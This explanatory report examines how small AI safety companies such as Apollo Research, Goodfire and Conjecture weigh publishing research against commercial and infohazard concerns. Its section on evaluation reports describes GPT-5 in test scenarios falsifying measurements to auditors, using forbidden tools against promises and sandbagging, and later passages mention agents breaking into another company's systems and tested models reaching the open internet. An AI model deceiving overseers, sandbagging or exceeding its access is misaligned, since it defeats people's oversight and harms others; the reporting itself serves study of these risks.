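# How small AI safety companies publish open research: incentives, disclosure and review

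## Small AI safety companies and what they publish

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, through faults or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. Large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of this research, alongside universities, government institutes and non-profit groups. Since about 2021, some small companies have joined them. They sell tests of AI models, software that monitors models in use, or tools for interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a trained model when it produces an output. They also publish some of their findings and release some of their tools for free.

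A small AI safety company is a firm that earns or plans to earn revenue, states that its main purpose is to make AI systems safer, and is far smaller than the leading AI developers. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks, has about 50 employees but was seeking money at a valuation of $1.5 billion in September 2026, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). By comparison, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) reported that the non-profit that oversees OpenAI was due an initial stake worth roughly $130 billion after that company's 2025 restructuring. The definition uses a company's stated purpose because outsiders can read its charter and announcements but cannot measure its intentions.

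### Legal forms

An ordinary for-profit company belongs to its shareholders, who may take its profits. A public benefit corporation (PBC) also has shareholders and may make a profit, but its charter commits it to a stated public purpose. A non-profit has no owners; it may charge for services, but any surplus stays in the organisation. Some projects are not legal entities and work under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established non-profit receives donations on their behalf and is responsible for their accounts.

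Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who use or oversee them, began under a fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) already listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as partners, and in the same update asked philanthropic funders for recurring seven-figure commitments. Apollo Research (2026) expected philanthropy to keep paying for part of its governance work and some of its research after the change.

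PBC status alone does not identify a safety company, because OpenAI is also a PBC. It also leaves open who will defend the public purpose. Luthien, another small safety group, is becoming a PBC. Its charter authorises a director elected by a separate "mission guardian" body, but Luthien says in an undated account that it has deferred the appointment and set no deadline.

Non-profits often do the same work as the companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside organisations to assess its models from within. Apollo and Goodfire, an interpretability company, are businesses; METR and Transluce are non-profits. METR had already studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report, which its *Progress Report March* (2026) describes. Unlike the non-profits, the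 companies need to sell something, so their publications can win them customers and can also be about their customers.

### Five companies

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in late 2021 as an ordinary for-profit company. It raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Its first product, released in early 2023, was an automatic transcription service called Verbalize. It mainly publishes exploratory posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and its secrecy rules keep other projects unpublished. Conjecture had at least 22 employees in 2023, but that figure is too old to be a reliable estimate of its present size.

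Leap Labs, also a for-profit, introduced itself in early 2023 with a plan to build a "universal interpretability engine". The engine would take in a model, ideally with its training data, and explain what the model had learned in terms a person could follow. The company expected to charge for access. Its early open output consisted of forum posts and preprints on interpretability methods.

Goodfire is a for-profit company with venture investors, founded in San Francisco in 2024. It sells an interpretability platform. Its main open output is a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two of Meta's Llama models, released in January 2025. SAEs are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025 and another round in February 2026.

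The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which counts Anthropic among its backers. The two sides reached no deal, according to a summary of that story by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. IT之家 also reports that Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026 and that Anthropic invested $1 million in 2025, which would be a very small share of the company at a similar valuation.

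Apollo Research announced itself in May 2023 and has since published papers and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do). Most of its work concerns scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Its product is Watcher, a monitoring tool for AI agents that write and run code. The venture firm 50Y led its seed round. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the company had three people in a new San Francisco office and planned to have more than ten there by the end of the year.

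Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in Tel Aviv in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs, according to *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*, a Hebrew profile of the company in Globes. It is a private, venture-backed company that sells security testing of AI models before their release. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million, at an estimated valuation of $450 million. Much of its open output appears in documents that its customers publish about their own models. The company became widely known in 2026, when misconfigured test environments let models under evaluation reach the open internet.

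These five companies do not represent the whole industry, because firms that publish little are hard to study. Most of the information about products and purposes comes from the companies themselves.

### Kinds of output

A forum post takes the least effort to publish. Conjecture favoured small, regular updates of this sort. Readers can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the examples fit it, and can question the authors in the comments. They can't tell whether the examples are typical unless the authors also release the rest of their data.

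A preprint, a research paper released before or without formal review, normally lets specialists judge the method, look for errors in the statistics and, given time and computing power, try to repeat the experiment. Apollo's interpretability team published three papers in its first year, according to the company's anniversary review (Apollo Research, 2024). One improved a method for training networks similar to sparse autoencoders. Another proposed a framework for interpretability based on the loss landscape, which is how a model's error changes as its parameters change, and a companion paper reported experiments. Readers can check the mathematics of such a framework on paper, but testing whether it describes real networks well requires experiments.

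An outsider who has the code can rerun an analysis, find bugs and see choices that were left out of the paper. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic, a large developer, released software that produces attribution graphs, diagrams that partly reveal the steps a model took to reach an output. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) explains that users can make graphs for their own prompts, then change the value of a feature (one direction in the model's internal activity, often matching a human concept) and watch how the output changes. This lets users test their explanations of the model's behavior, because someone with a mistaken explanation will tend to predict the wrong change. The software works on models with downloadable weights, including Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, so outsiders can test the method but cannot use the release to repeat Anthropic's findings about its own closed models.

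Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights of Goodfire's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can test whether a feature responds to the concept on its label, including on text the company never tried. They can't tell from the weights alone which data was used in training or how many earlier attempts failed.

Outsiders can check a published dataset by looking for wrong labels, duplicates and gaps, or by training a model on it and comparing the result with the published one. A benchmark adds a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so anyone can test a new model and compare its score with earlier ones. Outsiders can also examine whether the tasks measure what the benchmark is named for. However, developers may train on published tasks, by accident or on purpose, and a high score then means little. Common software makes comparisons easier. In November 2024 Apollo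 Research adopted Inspect, an evaluation framework from the British government's AI safety institute, and committed to contributing features and possibly example tests. Other Inspect users can rerun a test written for the framework without rebuilding the supporting code.

Evaluation reports are harder to check. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its release and wrote up the results for OpenAI's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. The longer analysis, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In the test scenarios, it still submitted falsified measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities. Apollo added that goals written into the model's instructions strongly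 influenced this behaviour. Outsiders can judge whether the examples support these descriptions and try similar scenarios on the public model, but they cannot repeat the original test, which required access before release.

Such a report depends heavily on what the developer lets the tester see. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 promised deep access. But in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Readers of the eventual reports will need to know the terms of access as well as the findings.

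A hosted tool runs on the company's servers. A security team testing a monitor such as Watcher could have a coding agent attempt a forbidden action repeatedly and count how often the monitor stops it. The count is useful evidence of how well the monitor handles the team's own cases, but the team would learn little about why it missed a case. The company may also have changed the system by the time somebody else repeats the test.

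### Open source, open weights and hosted access

Companies use the word "open" for arrangements that give users very different powers. Open source, in the strict sense, means that the source code comes with a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and share it for any purpose, including commercial use. Open weights means that users can download a trained model's parameters, with or without the training code and data. They can keep a copy, run it privately and alter it, but they can't rebuild the model from scratch without the code and data. With hosted access, users have no copy of the model, and the company can end the service at any time.

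The licence determines what people may lawfully do with a file once they have it. Anyone can read code on a public website, but if it carries no licence, copyright law gives them no general right to reuse it. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow nearly every use, including sale, provided that the user keeps the required notices. A copyleft licence such as the GPL also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to offer its source code on the same terms. Model developers often write their own licences. Meta's terms for Llama 3 rule out certain uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so the licence is not open source in the strict sense. Goodfire called its SAEs open source, but they are of little use without the Llama models they describe, so a researcher has to comply with Meta's terms as well as Goodfire's.

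A single company can mix these arrangements. When Leap Labs introduced its engine, it had not settled on a licence. It was considering either keeping the engine proprietary and selling access through its servers, with a free version for selected researchers, or open-sourcing the engine and charging for a hosted version and help fitting it to customers' systems. Only the open-source plan would have let outsiders inspect the engine itself.

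### The scale of large developers' releases

Much larger organisations than the small AI safety companies also release their work for free. On 19 December 2025 Google DeepMind released interpretability tools for every size of Gemma 3, its family of open-weights language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools include SAEs and transcoders (networks that imitate part of a model's computation in a more readable form) for every layer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data and training over 1 trillion parameters in total, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has. Google DeepMind believed it to be the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. People who lack the computing power to run the tools can try a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a hosted site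 that also displays Anthropic's attribution graphs.

A small company has little to gain from repeating this work on Gemma 3, but it can cover models that the large developers' releases leave out. Goodfire's January 2025 release included SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, which is from another family and more than twice the size of the largest Gemma 3. In February 2026 its engineers published a guide to collecting internal activity from a trillion-parameter model. The company has also applied interpretability to genomic medicine and materials science through partnerships, where the models and questions differ from those in work on chatbots.

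Small companies can also contribute by testing other developers' models. Google DeepMind cannot give an independent opinion of its own models, however many tools it publishes for Gemma. Apollo's report on GPT-5 came from a separate organisation, though one that relied on OpenAI for access. Companies with a product in use may also see failures that never appear in a laboratory. In May 2026 Apollo said it planned to publish risk reports based on large-scale deployments of coding agents, alongside its research on monitoring. It may find it harder to get customers' permission to publish unflattering findings than to get the data.

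## Why a small company gives research away

Many companies pay for research and then publish the results where competitors can read them, even though they usually hope to be the ones who profit. Gans, Murray and Stern call it an enduring puzzle that firms fund basic research, send their scientists to conferences and even appear to promote them for publishing. Much of the economic evidence comes from open source software and scientists' job offers, and it is older than any AI safety company. The same benefits and drawbacks still apply to a company that sells an AI monitor or an interpretability platform, though their sizes may be very different.

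### What the company gains

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, argued that a firm profits from releasing code it could have sold only if the release raises its profit on something else it sells by more than the profit it gives up on the code. Hewlett-Packard, for example, released software to help programmers adapt Linux, a free operating system, to its machines, and expected to sell related consulting. A firm that is too small to sell the code successfully, or that lags far behind the market leader, has the strongest reason to release it because it has little profit to lose. Lerner and Tirole reasoned from four case studies and existing theory and did not measure these effects.

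Leap Labs considered opening its interpretability engine and charging for hosting and integration. Free code would bring in users, and some would rather pay than run the engine themselves. Goodfire's free SAEs could help its paid platform in a similar way, since a researcher who already uses them needs less persuading to try the company's other tools. Whether this approach is profitable depends on how many free users become customers, which only the company can count. The company also has to keep selling the paid version, and Goodfire later withdrew its hosted tool.

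Publishing also helps with hiring. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers at once, and found that employers offered less money when they let researchers pursue and publish their own work. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. Comparing salaries across researchers would mislead, because the most capable may get both higher pay and more freedom to publish.

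*The Price of Silence*, by Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, examines how much extra pay scientists want for giving up publication. More capable and better-trained scientists wanted more. Those who valued publishing mainly because it helped them get jobs wanted less than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. If AI researchers are similar, a company that forbids publishing would have to pay the largest premium to the people it most wants to hire. The figures may not carry over, because AI researchers can earn far more than postdoctoral biologists and may also receive shares.

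The same publications make staff easier to poach. Lerner and Tirole mention that Apple stopped crediting its key programmers partly for this reason. A small safety company faces a greater risk than Apple did, because the large developers that read its papers can usually outbid it for the people who wrote them.

Customers and investors read the papers too. A buyer can't easily judge a test for deception before paying for it, but the buyer's specialists can read a paper about the method and look for mistakes. Released code is more informative, because a reader can see how hard the problem was and whether the solution was clever. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had shown their ability in open source work before they raised venture capital. Apollo Research reported quickly growing demand for its research and evaluations when it became a public benefit corporation. By then it had been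 publishing for more than two years, but AI models had also become much more capable, so it's hard to say how much of the demand came from the papers.

Outside feedback helps a company that publishes its research, but often only modestly. Lerner and Tirole cite a count of nearly 13,000 contributors to 3,149 open source projects, more than three-quarters of whom contributed only once. For every person who contributes code, about five only report errors. When Netscape released part of its browser code in 1998, it received about two dozen postings from outside developers in the first year, largely because the program's parts were too interdependent for outsiders to work on one alone. A set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is easier to work with in pieces, because someone can examine one feature without understanding the rest.

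Researchers who publish also notice outside discoveries sooner. Lerner and Tirole describe drug companies that encouraged their staff to do basic research and had much more productive laboratories than their peers. This was probably because their scientists spotted promising outside work earlier and top scientists wanted to join them.

A company can also publish to influence standards. On 29 September 2026 Apollo Research argued that outside testers need the same access as a developer's employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Its principles for these "embedded" evaluations, published the next day, call for public reports. In November Apollo announced a four-month pilot with OpenAI involving six evaluators. If developers or regulators adopt the principles, Apollo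 will already have experience of the work they require. Apollo therefore has a commercial interest in its argument, though the argument may still be correct.

### What the company gives up

A company can make money from knowledge its competitors lack. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post about large developers, suggests two reasons they might keep safety techniques private. Safer models are often more useful and therefore easier to sell, and a developer that can quickly show compliance when regulation tightens could take customers from slower competitors. These are possible motives, which the post does not measure. A small company may have even more to lose by publishing, because a customer who can read exactly how its monitor works may decide to build one instead of buying it.

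Preparing work for release takes staff time, because somebody has to clean up the code, write instructions, remove customers' data and answer questions. Netscape eventually had to restructure its program before outsiders could contribute much. Volunteers seldom do this sort of work, since programmers get little recognition for technical support or easy interfaces, so the company has to pay for it.

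Published findings can directly reduce sales. If a company reports that its monitor misses a certain type of attack, customers may choose another supplier, and competitors will probably quote the report. The company may also be blamed if someone misuses its work, such as by using a published red-teaming method (a way of attacking a model to find its weaknesses) against a system in use. The company would bear only part of the harm from such misuse, with the rest falling on the victims.

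### A simple release rule

These gains and costs can be put into a simple rule. A company releases a piece of work when

A + R + F > E + P + H

The benefits are A, the gain from adoption, including influence on standards; R, the gain in hiring and reputation, including credibility with customers and investors; and F, the value of outside feedback. The costs are E, lost exclusivity and sales; P, the cost of preparation; and H, the company's own share of any harm. Each term is an expected value, so a 10 percent chance of losing a $1 million contract counts as $100,000.

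The two cases below are invented, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

| | A software tool | A negative result about the company's own product |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 200 | 0 |
| Hiring and reputation | 150 | 40 |
| Feedback | 50 | 20 |
| **Total gains** | **400** | **60** |
| Lost exclusivity and sales | 100 | 150 |
| Preparation | 80 | 60 |
| Own share of harm | 10 | 0 |
| **Total costs** | **190** | **210** |
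| **Net gain to the company** | **210** | **−150** |

The company releases the tool and withholds the negative result. Suppose the negative result would be worth 500 to other people, such as customers who rely too heavily on the product. Publishing it would produce a net benefit of 350 (500 minus the company's loss of 150), but the company has no financial reason to do so. It would publish the result if a funder paid it slightly more than 150.

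The managers might also care about other people. If they value each dollar of benefit to outsiders at a fraction *w* of a dollar to the company, they publish when *w* is above 0.3, because 500 × *w* is then greater than 150. A purely profit-seeking company has a *w* of zero. Much of the debate over whether safety companies should seek profit is about whether their *w* will stay high once they have investors and customers.

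The rule can also lead a company to publish too much. Suppose the 10 in the first column is the company's one percent share of an expected harm of 1,000. Other people would bear the remaining 990, and the company would still release the tool even if outsiders gained little from it.

Under this rule, companies will release tools that make their paid products more useful and keep the paid products closed. They will publish good results about their own products more often than bad ones. A young company with few sales to protect will be relatively open and become less so as its product succeeds. A company that is hiring heavily will publish more. Formats that take little work, such as forum posts, will be common even when the expected gain is small.

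To test these predictions, researchers would need a list of every study a company finished, published or not, with the date it learned each result. They could then compare how often the company published favourable and unfavourable results, and check whether the pattern changed after a product launch or a funding round. They would also need estimates of the gains and costs made before each decision to publish. Otherwise they could explain away any surprising release by assuming it helped the company's reputation. If a company regularly published failures of its own product that customers could not have found themselves, that would be evidence against the simple version of the rule, in which *w* is zero.

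A company could make its good results more credible by announcing a study before running it and promising to publish whatever it finds. Customers who suspect that a company hides its bad results have reason to discount its good ones, so the promise might raise the value of the good results enough to outweigh the harm from publishing the bad ones.

### Evidence from larger companies

The available measurements cover large developers and makers of AI agents. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.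 Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities.

Strauss and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives are partly responsible, because companies have reasons to avoid studying or publicising problems that could hurt sales or attract regulation. Their own comparison leaves some doubt about this, since the universities had no product to protect and their share was only 6 percent. Strauss and colleagues also point out that outside researchers can't get data on how people use deployed systems, which could explain the universities' low share even if profit played no part. The count leaves out the system cards of OpenAI and Anthropic, and published papers can't show what companies chose not to publish.

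A second survey looked more directly at what developers disclose. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 leading AI agents had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, though developers shared plenty of information about what the agents could do. This fits the release rule, since information about abilities attracts buyers and safety evidence may put them off.

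Small safety companies may not behave the way the agent developers do. A company that sells evaluations gains by publishing evidence of danger in other firms' models, because doing so also advertises its services. Its incentives resemble those of the agent developers mainly when the evidence reflects badly on its own tools or on a customer it wants to keep.

### Hobbhahn's argument for AGI safety products

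Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, thinks the incentives for profit and safety sometimes align. He explained why in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post published alongside the announcement of Apollo's conversion in January 2026. By AGI he means systems that could automate AI safety research, for instance by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or more. An AGI safety product makes such systems meaningfully safer and also makes money. He finds the argument less clear for superintelligent systems.

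Hobbhahn says a safety company's product should speed up safety work more than it speeds up AI development in general, or make advanced agents safer to deploy. There should be a clear reason to expect that it will still help when systems reach AGI. Improving it for customers should also improve safety at the frontier, so that serving them doesn't draw the company away from the most important problems. He considers evaluations, agent monitoring, interpretability, red-teaming and computer security good candidates, and names Goodfire and Irregular among the companies already building such products. He thinks theoretical research and most governance work belong in non-profits or governments.

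The argument depends on the claim that lessons from today's products will transfer to later systems. Hobbhahn expects the first systems that can automate AI research to be larger versions of current ones, with the same basic design and much more training on long tasks. If so, testing software would need only modest changes, and agents would probably still act through code that people can read. He also expects tools built for one problem to help with others. Access controls that keep out human intruders would help contain a misaligned model, and a well-calibrated monitor could learn to look for new kinds of failure. Companies can improve these tools quickly on common problems, where they have plenty of data, and then apply them to rarer and more dangerous ones. Hobbhahn says that people who expect safety to depend on theoretical breakthroughs should not accept his conclusion.

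Hobbhahn also argues that safety research will need far more money as AI systems take over more of it. He estimated that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records one grant of $2,178,700 from before the conversion, about a fifth of the low end of that range. He believes venture investors usually move faster than philanthropic funders. He doesn't expect purely profit-seeking firms to do the work well without people who understand the risks, because the worst failures have to be prevented before customers experience them.

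Hobbhahn also warns that a company can get "pulled sideways" when the profitable work is close to the useful work but not the same. It might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, find that they pay more for capability tests and training environments, and gradually become a supplier of those. Or it might find too few developers to support it, turn to ordinary business customers, and learn little about advanced systems from their problems. He worries about motivated reasoning too, including his own. A manager can always argue that a profitable detour will pay for more safety work later, and because the argument is sometimes correct, it is hard to tell when it isn't.

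He thinks monitoring is the most promising product but acknowledged that nobody had yet verified this in practice. In the comments, a reader who was considering building monitors asked whether monitors would just make AI more reliable for businesses, and so more profitable to develop. Apollo replied that monitors probably do make commercial AI more useful, but are unlikely to advance frontier AI when hundreds of people at the large developers already work on that full-time. The reader also noted that monitors could collect many reproducible examples of misalignment from real work, which researchers badly need, but that these might contain a customer's private code.

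Apollo Research designed the conversion to keep some of these pressures away from its researchers. It set up a separate product team and said it would also expand its research. The new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the non-profit at an outside firm's valuation. Apollo also reserved the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took the third seat on what was then a three-person board.

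### Customers or grantmakers

Critics of the for-profit route argue that profit distorts incentives more than grants do. Customers buy products to solve their own immediate problems, and most don't care whether a purchase lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Grantmakers in AI safety do care, so a group that changes its work to please them is still trying to reduce that risk, but in the way the grantmaker prefers. A company may grow faster than a grant-funded group, but that doesn't help if it is working on the wrong thing.

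Defenders reply that grant-funded groups have to please people too. They choose topics that funders like, seek publication at prestigious conferences, and can spend years on a mistaken idea because nobody has to buy the result. They also depend on a few funders, and the FTX Future Fund, a large source of AI safety grants, collapsed in 2022. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a post from people at AE, a consulting business that hopes to launch such companies, recommends taking on a smaller problem and using customers' opinions as feedback. It argues that every decision-maker answers to somebody, so the quality of decisions depends on who that is.

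A footnote in the same post adds the caveat that customers tell a company what society believes about a problem, which may differ from the truth. A customer will soon notice if a monitor fails to stop an agent from deleting a database, but can't easily tell whether it would catch a system that was deliberately hiding its actions, and may be equally satisfied either way. Market feedback is therefore most useful for failures that are frequent and visible. Hobbhahn's argument depends on those failures resembling the rare ones, and a company can't tell from its sales figures whether they do.

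Under the release rule, a non-profit has a clear advantage over a company in publishing bad news only when its funders don't punish it for doing so. If a non-profit had obtained the negative result in the second invented case, about a free tool of its own, it would have no sales to lose. Its gains and preparation costs would both be 60, so even a slight concern for other people would lead it to publish. But if publishing carried a one in two chance of losing a $300,000 grant, the non-profit would face the same expected loss of 150 as the company.

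Neither side has much evidence about actual companies. In the discussion under *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, one commenter claimed that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to companies that build general-purpose frontier models. Another listed Goodfire, Gray Swan (a security company) and Conjecture as beneficial. Neither commenter gave a way to measure the benefit or harm. People later disputed Goodfire's research direction.

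Some groups choose a legal form for practical reasons. Luthien said it chose a for-profit structure because grant cycles moved more slowly than the market for coding agents and because the startup programme it had joined required one. The founder of another safety startup, Fulcrum Research, commented under Hobbhahn's post that no investor in its first funding round had seemed to care that it was a public benefit corporation. Apollo was offered more money in its first round than it accepted. These are a few early-stage deals, and later investors might be more demanding.

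The legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that special corporate structures offer much protection. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss's study of OpenAI and Anthropic, finds that directors of ordinary American corporations can already put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value. Courts rarely overrule them. Independent directors may have formal power but give way to whoever controls the money and computing the company needs, and they usually know less about the technology than the founders do. Weiss also warns that unusual structures may discourage investors and skilled staff. A company of Apollo's size doesn't need billions of dollars of computing, so its investors may have less power over it. But Apollo's announcement mentions no veto for mission directors, and without one the two other members of a three-person board can outvote Kokotajlo.

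## Deciding what to hold back

Research meant to make AI systems safer can also make them more capable. Someone who works out how a language model stores facts might find a way to detect false answers, and also a cheaper way to train the next model. A company that publishes both findings may speed up the development of a dangerous system, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Deleting the work later achieves very little once other people have copied the files or understood the ideas.

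In reply to a forum question about Conjecture's publication rules, Connor Leahy said he thought serious work on aligning systems like today's was almost guaranteed to turn up ideas that increase capabilities. He suggested that one of the main limits on current models may be that they don't reliably do what people want. A method that fixes this makes a model safer, but also more useful and more worth building.

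How much harm a release does depends on how much it improves capabilities and how soon someone else would have found the same thing. A list of prompts that confuse one chatbot is little help to anyone training a new model, while a faster training method helps every developer, including those with no interest in safety. Companies also hold work back for other reasons. For example, Goodfire removed some features from the tools it released, and testers who find a flaw in another firm's model often tell that firm before they publish.

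### Conjecture's break with EleutherAI

Conjecture's founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, an online research community that Leahy co-founded in 2020. EleutherAI trained language models and gave them away. When Conjecture announced itself in April 2022, it adopted a rule of non-disclosure by default, under which it would keep its research and trained models inside the company unless it decided to release them.

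Leahy denied that EleutherAI had ever published everything. He wrote that it would not have released a model larger or better than any that already existed, and that it had kept some discoveries private. But a community that works in public has limited ability to keep an idea from spreading. He wanted Conjecture to make each release a deliberate choice, not to make publishing as hard as possible. A group that starts by keeping work private has time to think and can still publish later. The company planned to ask outside alignment researchers about each piece of work, and to release models only case by case.

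This argument is strongest when a delay does little harm. But if a company holds back a useful safety method for two years, other researchers have to work without it during that time. Conjecture believed that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) was not many years away. If so, a long delay could use up much of the time in which the method might help.

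### Secret, private or public

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, posted on 29 July 2022, turned the default into a procedure. Conjecture used "infohazard" to mean information that speeds up the arrival of AGI, though some people use the word for information that harms whoever hears it. It excluded information that was merely bad for its reputation. Its examples include code, techniques and theories that help people train networks faster. They also include the fact that Conjecture uses, or is interested in using, a publicly known training technique, because the news would draw attention to the technique.

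Staff had to mark every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals, possibly including outsiders, could know about a secret project. Specified groups, such as Conjecture and another research organisation, could know about a private project, but nobody could post about it on a forum or describe it in a paper. Staff could discuss a public project with anyone, though the company still expected them to use discretion.

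Conjecture applied the marking to a whole project or code repository where possible, because people find it easier to keep one large secret than many small ones. It accepted that some harmless findings would be withheld along with the harmful ones.

Each secret or private project needed an access document. For a secret project, this listed everyone who knew about it and any facts the members had agreed to share more widely. These "whitelisted" facts still counted as private, so members could tell selected groups but could not publish them. Staff were to share sensitive information in speech rather than in writing when they could. They could say they were working on something secret, but ideally nobody without a need to know would learn even how many secret projects existed. If someone asked directly, staff were to acknowledge that a secrecy policy applied and explain why.

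Leahy, then the chief executive, was the "infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. He and the leader of each new project chose its level. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" was supposed to start as secret. Leahy also judged whether a leak was deliberate. If it was, the company would dismiss the person responsible, however senior. If Leahy came under suspicion, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would judge the case.

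The lists were so short because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all keep them is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. At 99 percent each it is 74 percent, and at 90 percent it is only 4 percent. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole staff would get out.

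Every member and the coordinator had to agree before a project could move from secret to private. Before a private project could become public, every member had to agree again, and so did a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The policy named four well-known alignment researchers as candidates, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but Conjecture was still asking people whether they would serve. Anyone who wanted to make a project more secret had to persuade the coordinator. The team would then, where feasible, tell everyone who already knew about the project about the change and add them to the list. Conjecture advised against trying to withdraw public information except in rare cases, since the attempt might attract more readers.

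### An imagined result

Suppose a Conjecture researcher is studying how language models represent true and false statements for a public project. She finds a few features that become active just before a model gives a false answer, which might make a good alarm for a monitoring tool. While checking this, she notices that the model learns those features late in training, and that training it on certain data earlier reduces the total computing needed by a fifth.

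Under the policy, she should take this privately to the project leader or to Leahy rather than bring it up at the next team meeting. They discuss what the finding covers, where she has written it down, who knows and who ought to know, and which level to give it. A new way to train networks faster is one of Conjecture's standard examples of an infohazard, so they split the work off as a secret project. She moves her notes and code to a restricted folder. She also has to remember that online documents keep old versions, so deleting a paragraph may not remove it. The access document lists five people: her, the project leader, two engineers and Leahy.

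Later she wants help from a statistician at another organisation. She asks the project leader and then tells the other members, any of whom can object. Leahy decides if someone objects. He can also refuse when nobody has objected, although he is supposed to do so only if he knows something the others don't. At a conference she meets a stranger with nearly the same idea. She may listen, but she can't discuss her own work, even if she will never get another chance to talk to him.

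After six months, the team wants to publish the alarm and keep the training method secret, but both belong to the same secret project. Whitelisting it would only let the team tell selected groups, and making the whole project public would release the training method too. The obvious solution is to give the alarm its own project, but Conjecture described splitting a secret project off a public one and gave no procedure for the reverse. Presumably Leahy and the project leader would assess the alarm as a new project.

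If the team marks the training method private, it needs outside reviewers to check that a paper about the alarm wouldn't give the method away. The reviewers can't judge this without knowing roughly what the method is, so the review also makes an accidental leak more likely. If five people know the method and each has a 95 percent chance of not leaking it, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 77 percent. Adding four reviewers lowers that to 63 percent.

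### Whether the policy still applies

Conjecture's site still carried the policy in August 2026, but it probably governs little work today. In March 2026 Leahy, who coordinated the policy, announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. Conjecture had asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements repeating the policy, and these may still bind former staff, depending on their terms.

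It is also unclear how closely the company followed the policy while it was fully active, though the documents are good evidence of how the founders thought about secrecy. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a shorter version that was on its site in December 2024, keeps the three levels and the rules for moving between them. It leaves out the names of possible outside reviewers, though a later passage still refers readers to the list. It also replaces the names in the coordinator's line of succession with job titles in one place but keeps them in another. Neither version records how many projects Conjecture marked secret, whether any outsider agreed to act as a reviewer, or whether a project ever moved from secret to public.

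### Judgement without criteria

Conjecture set out in detail who must agree to a release but gave them almost no criteria for deciding. The discussion at the start of a project covers the content of the work, who knows about it and which level to propose. It doesn't cover how large the capability gain might be, how soon other people will discover the same thing, or how much the work would help safety. So two careful people could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the imagined alarm.

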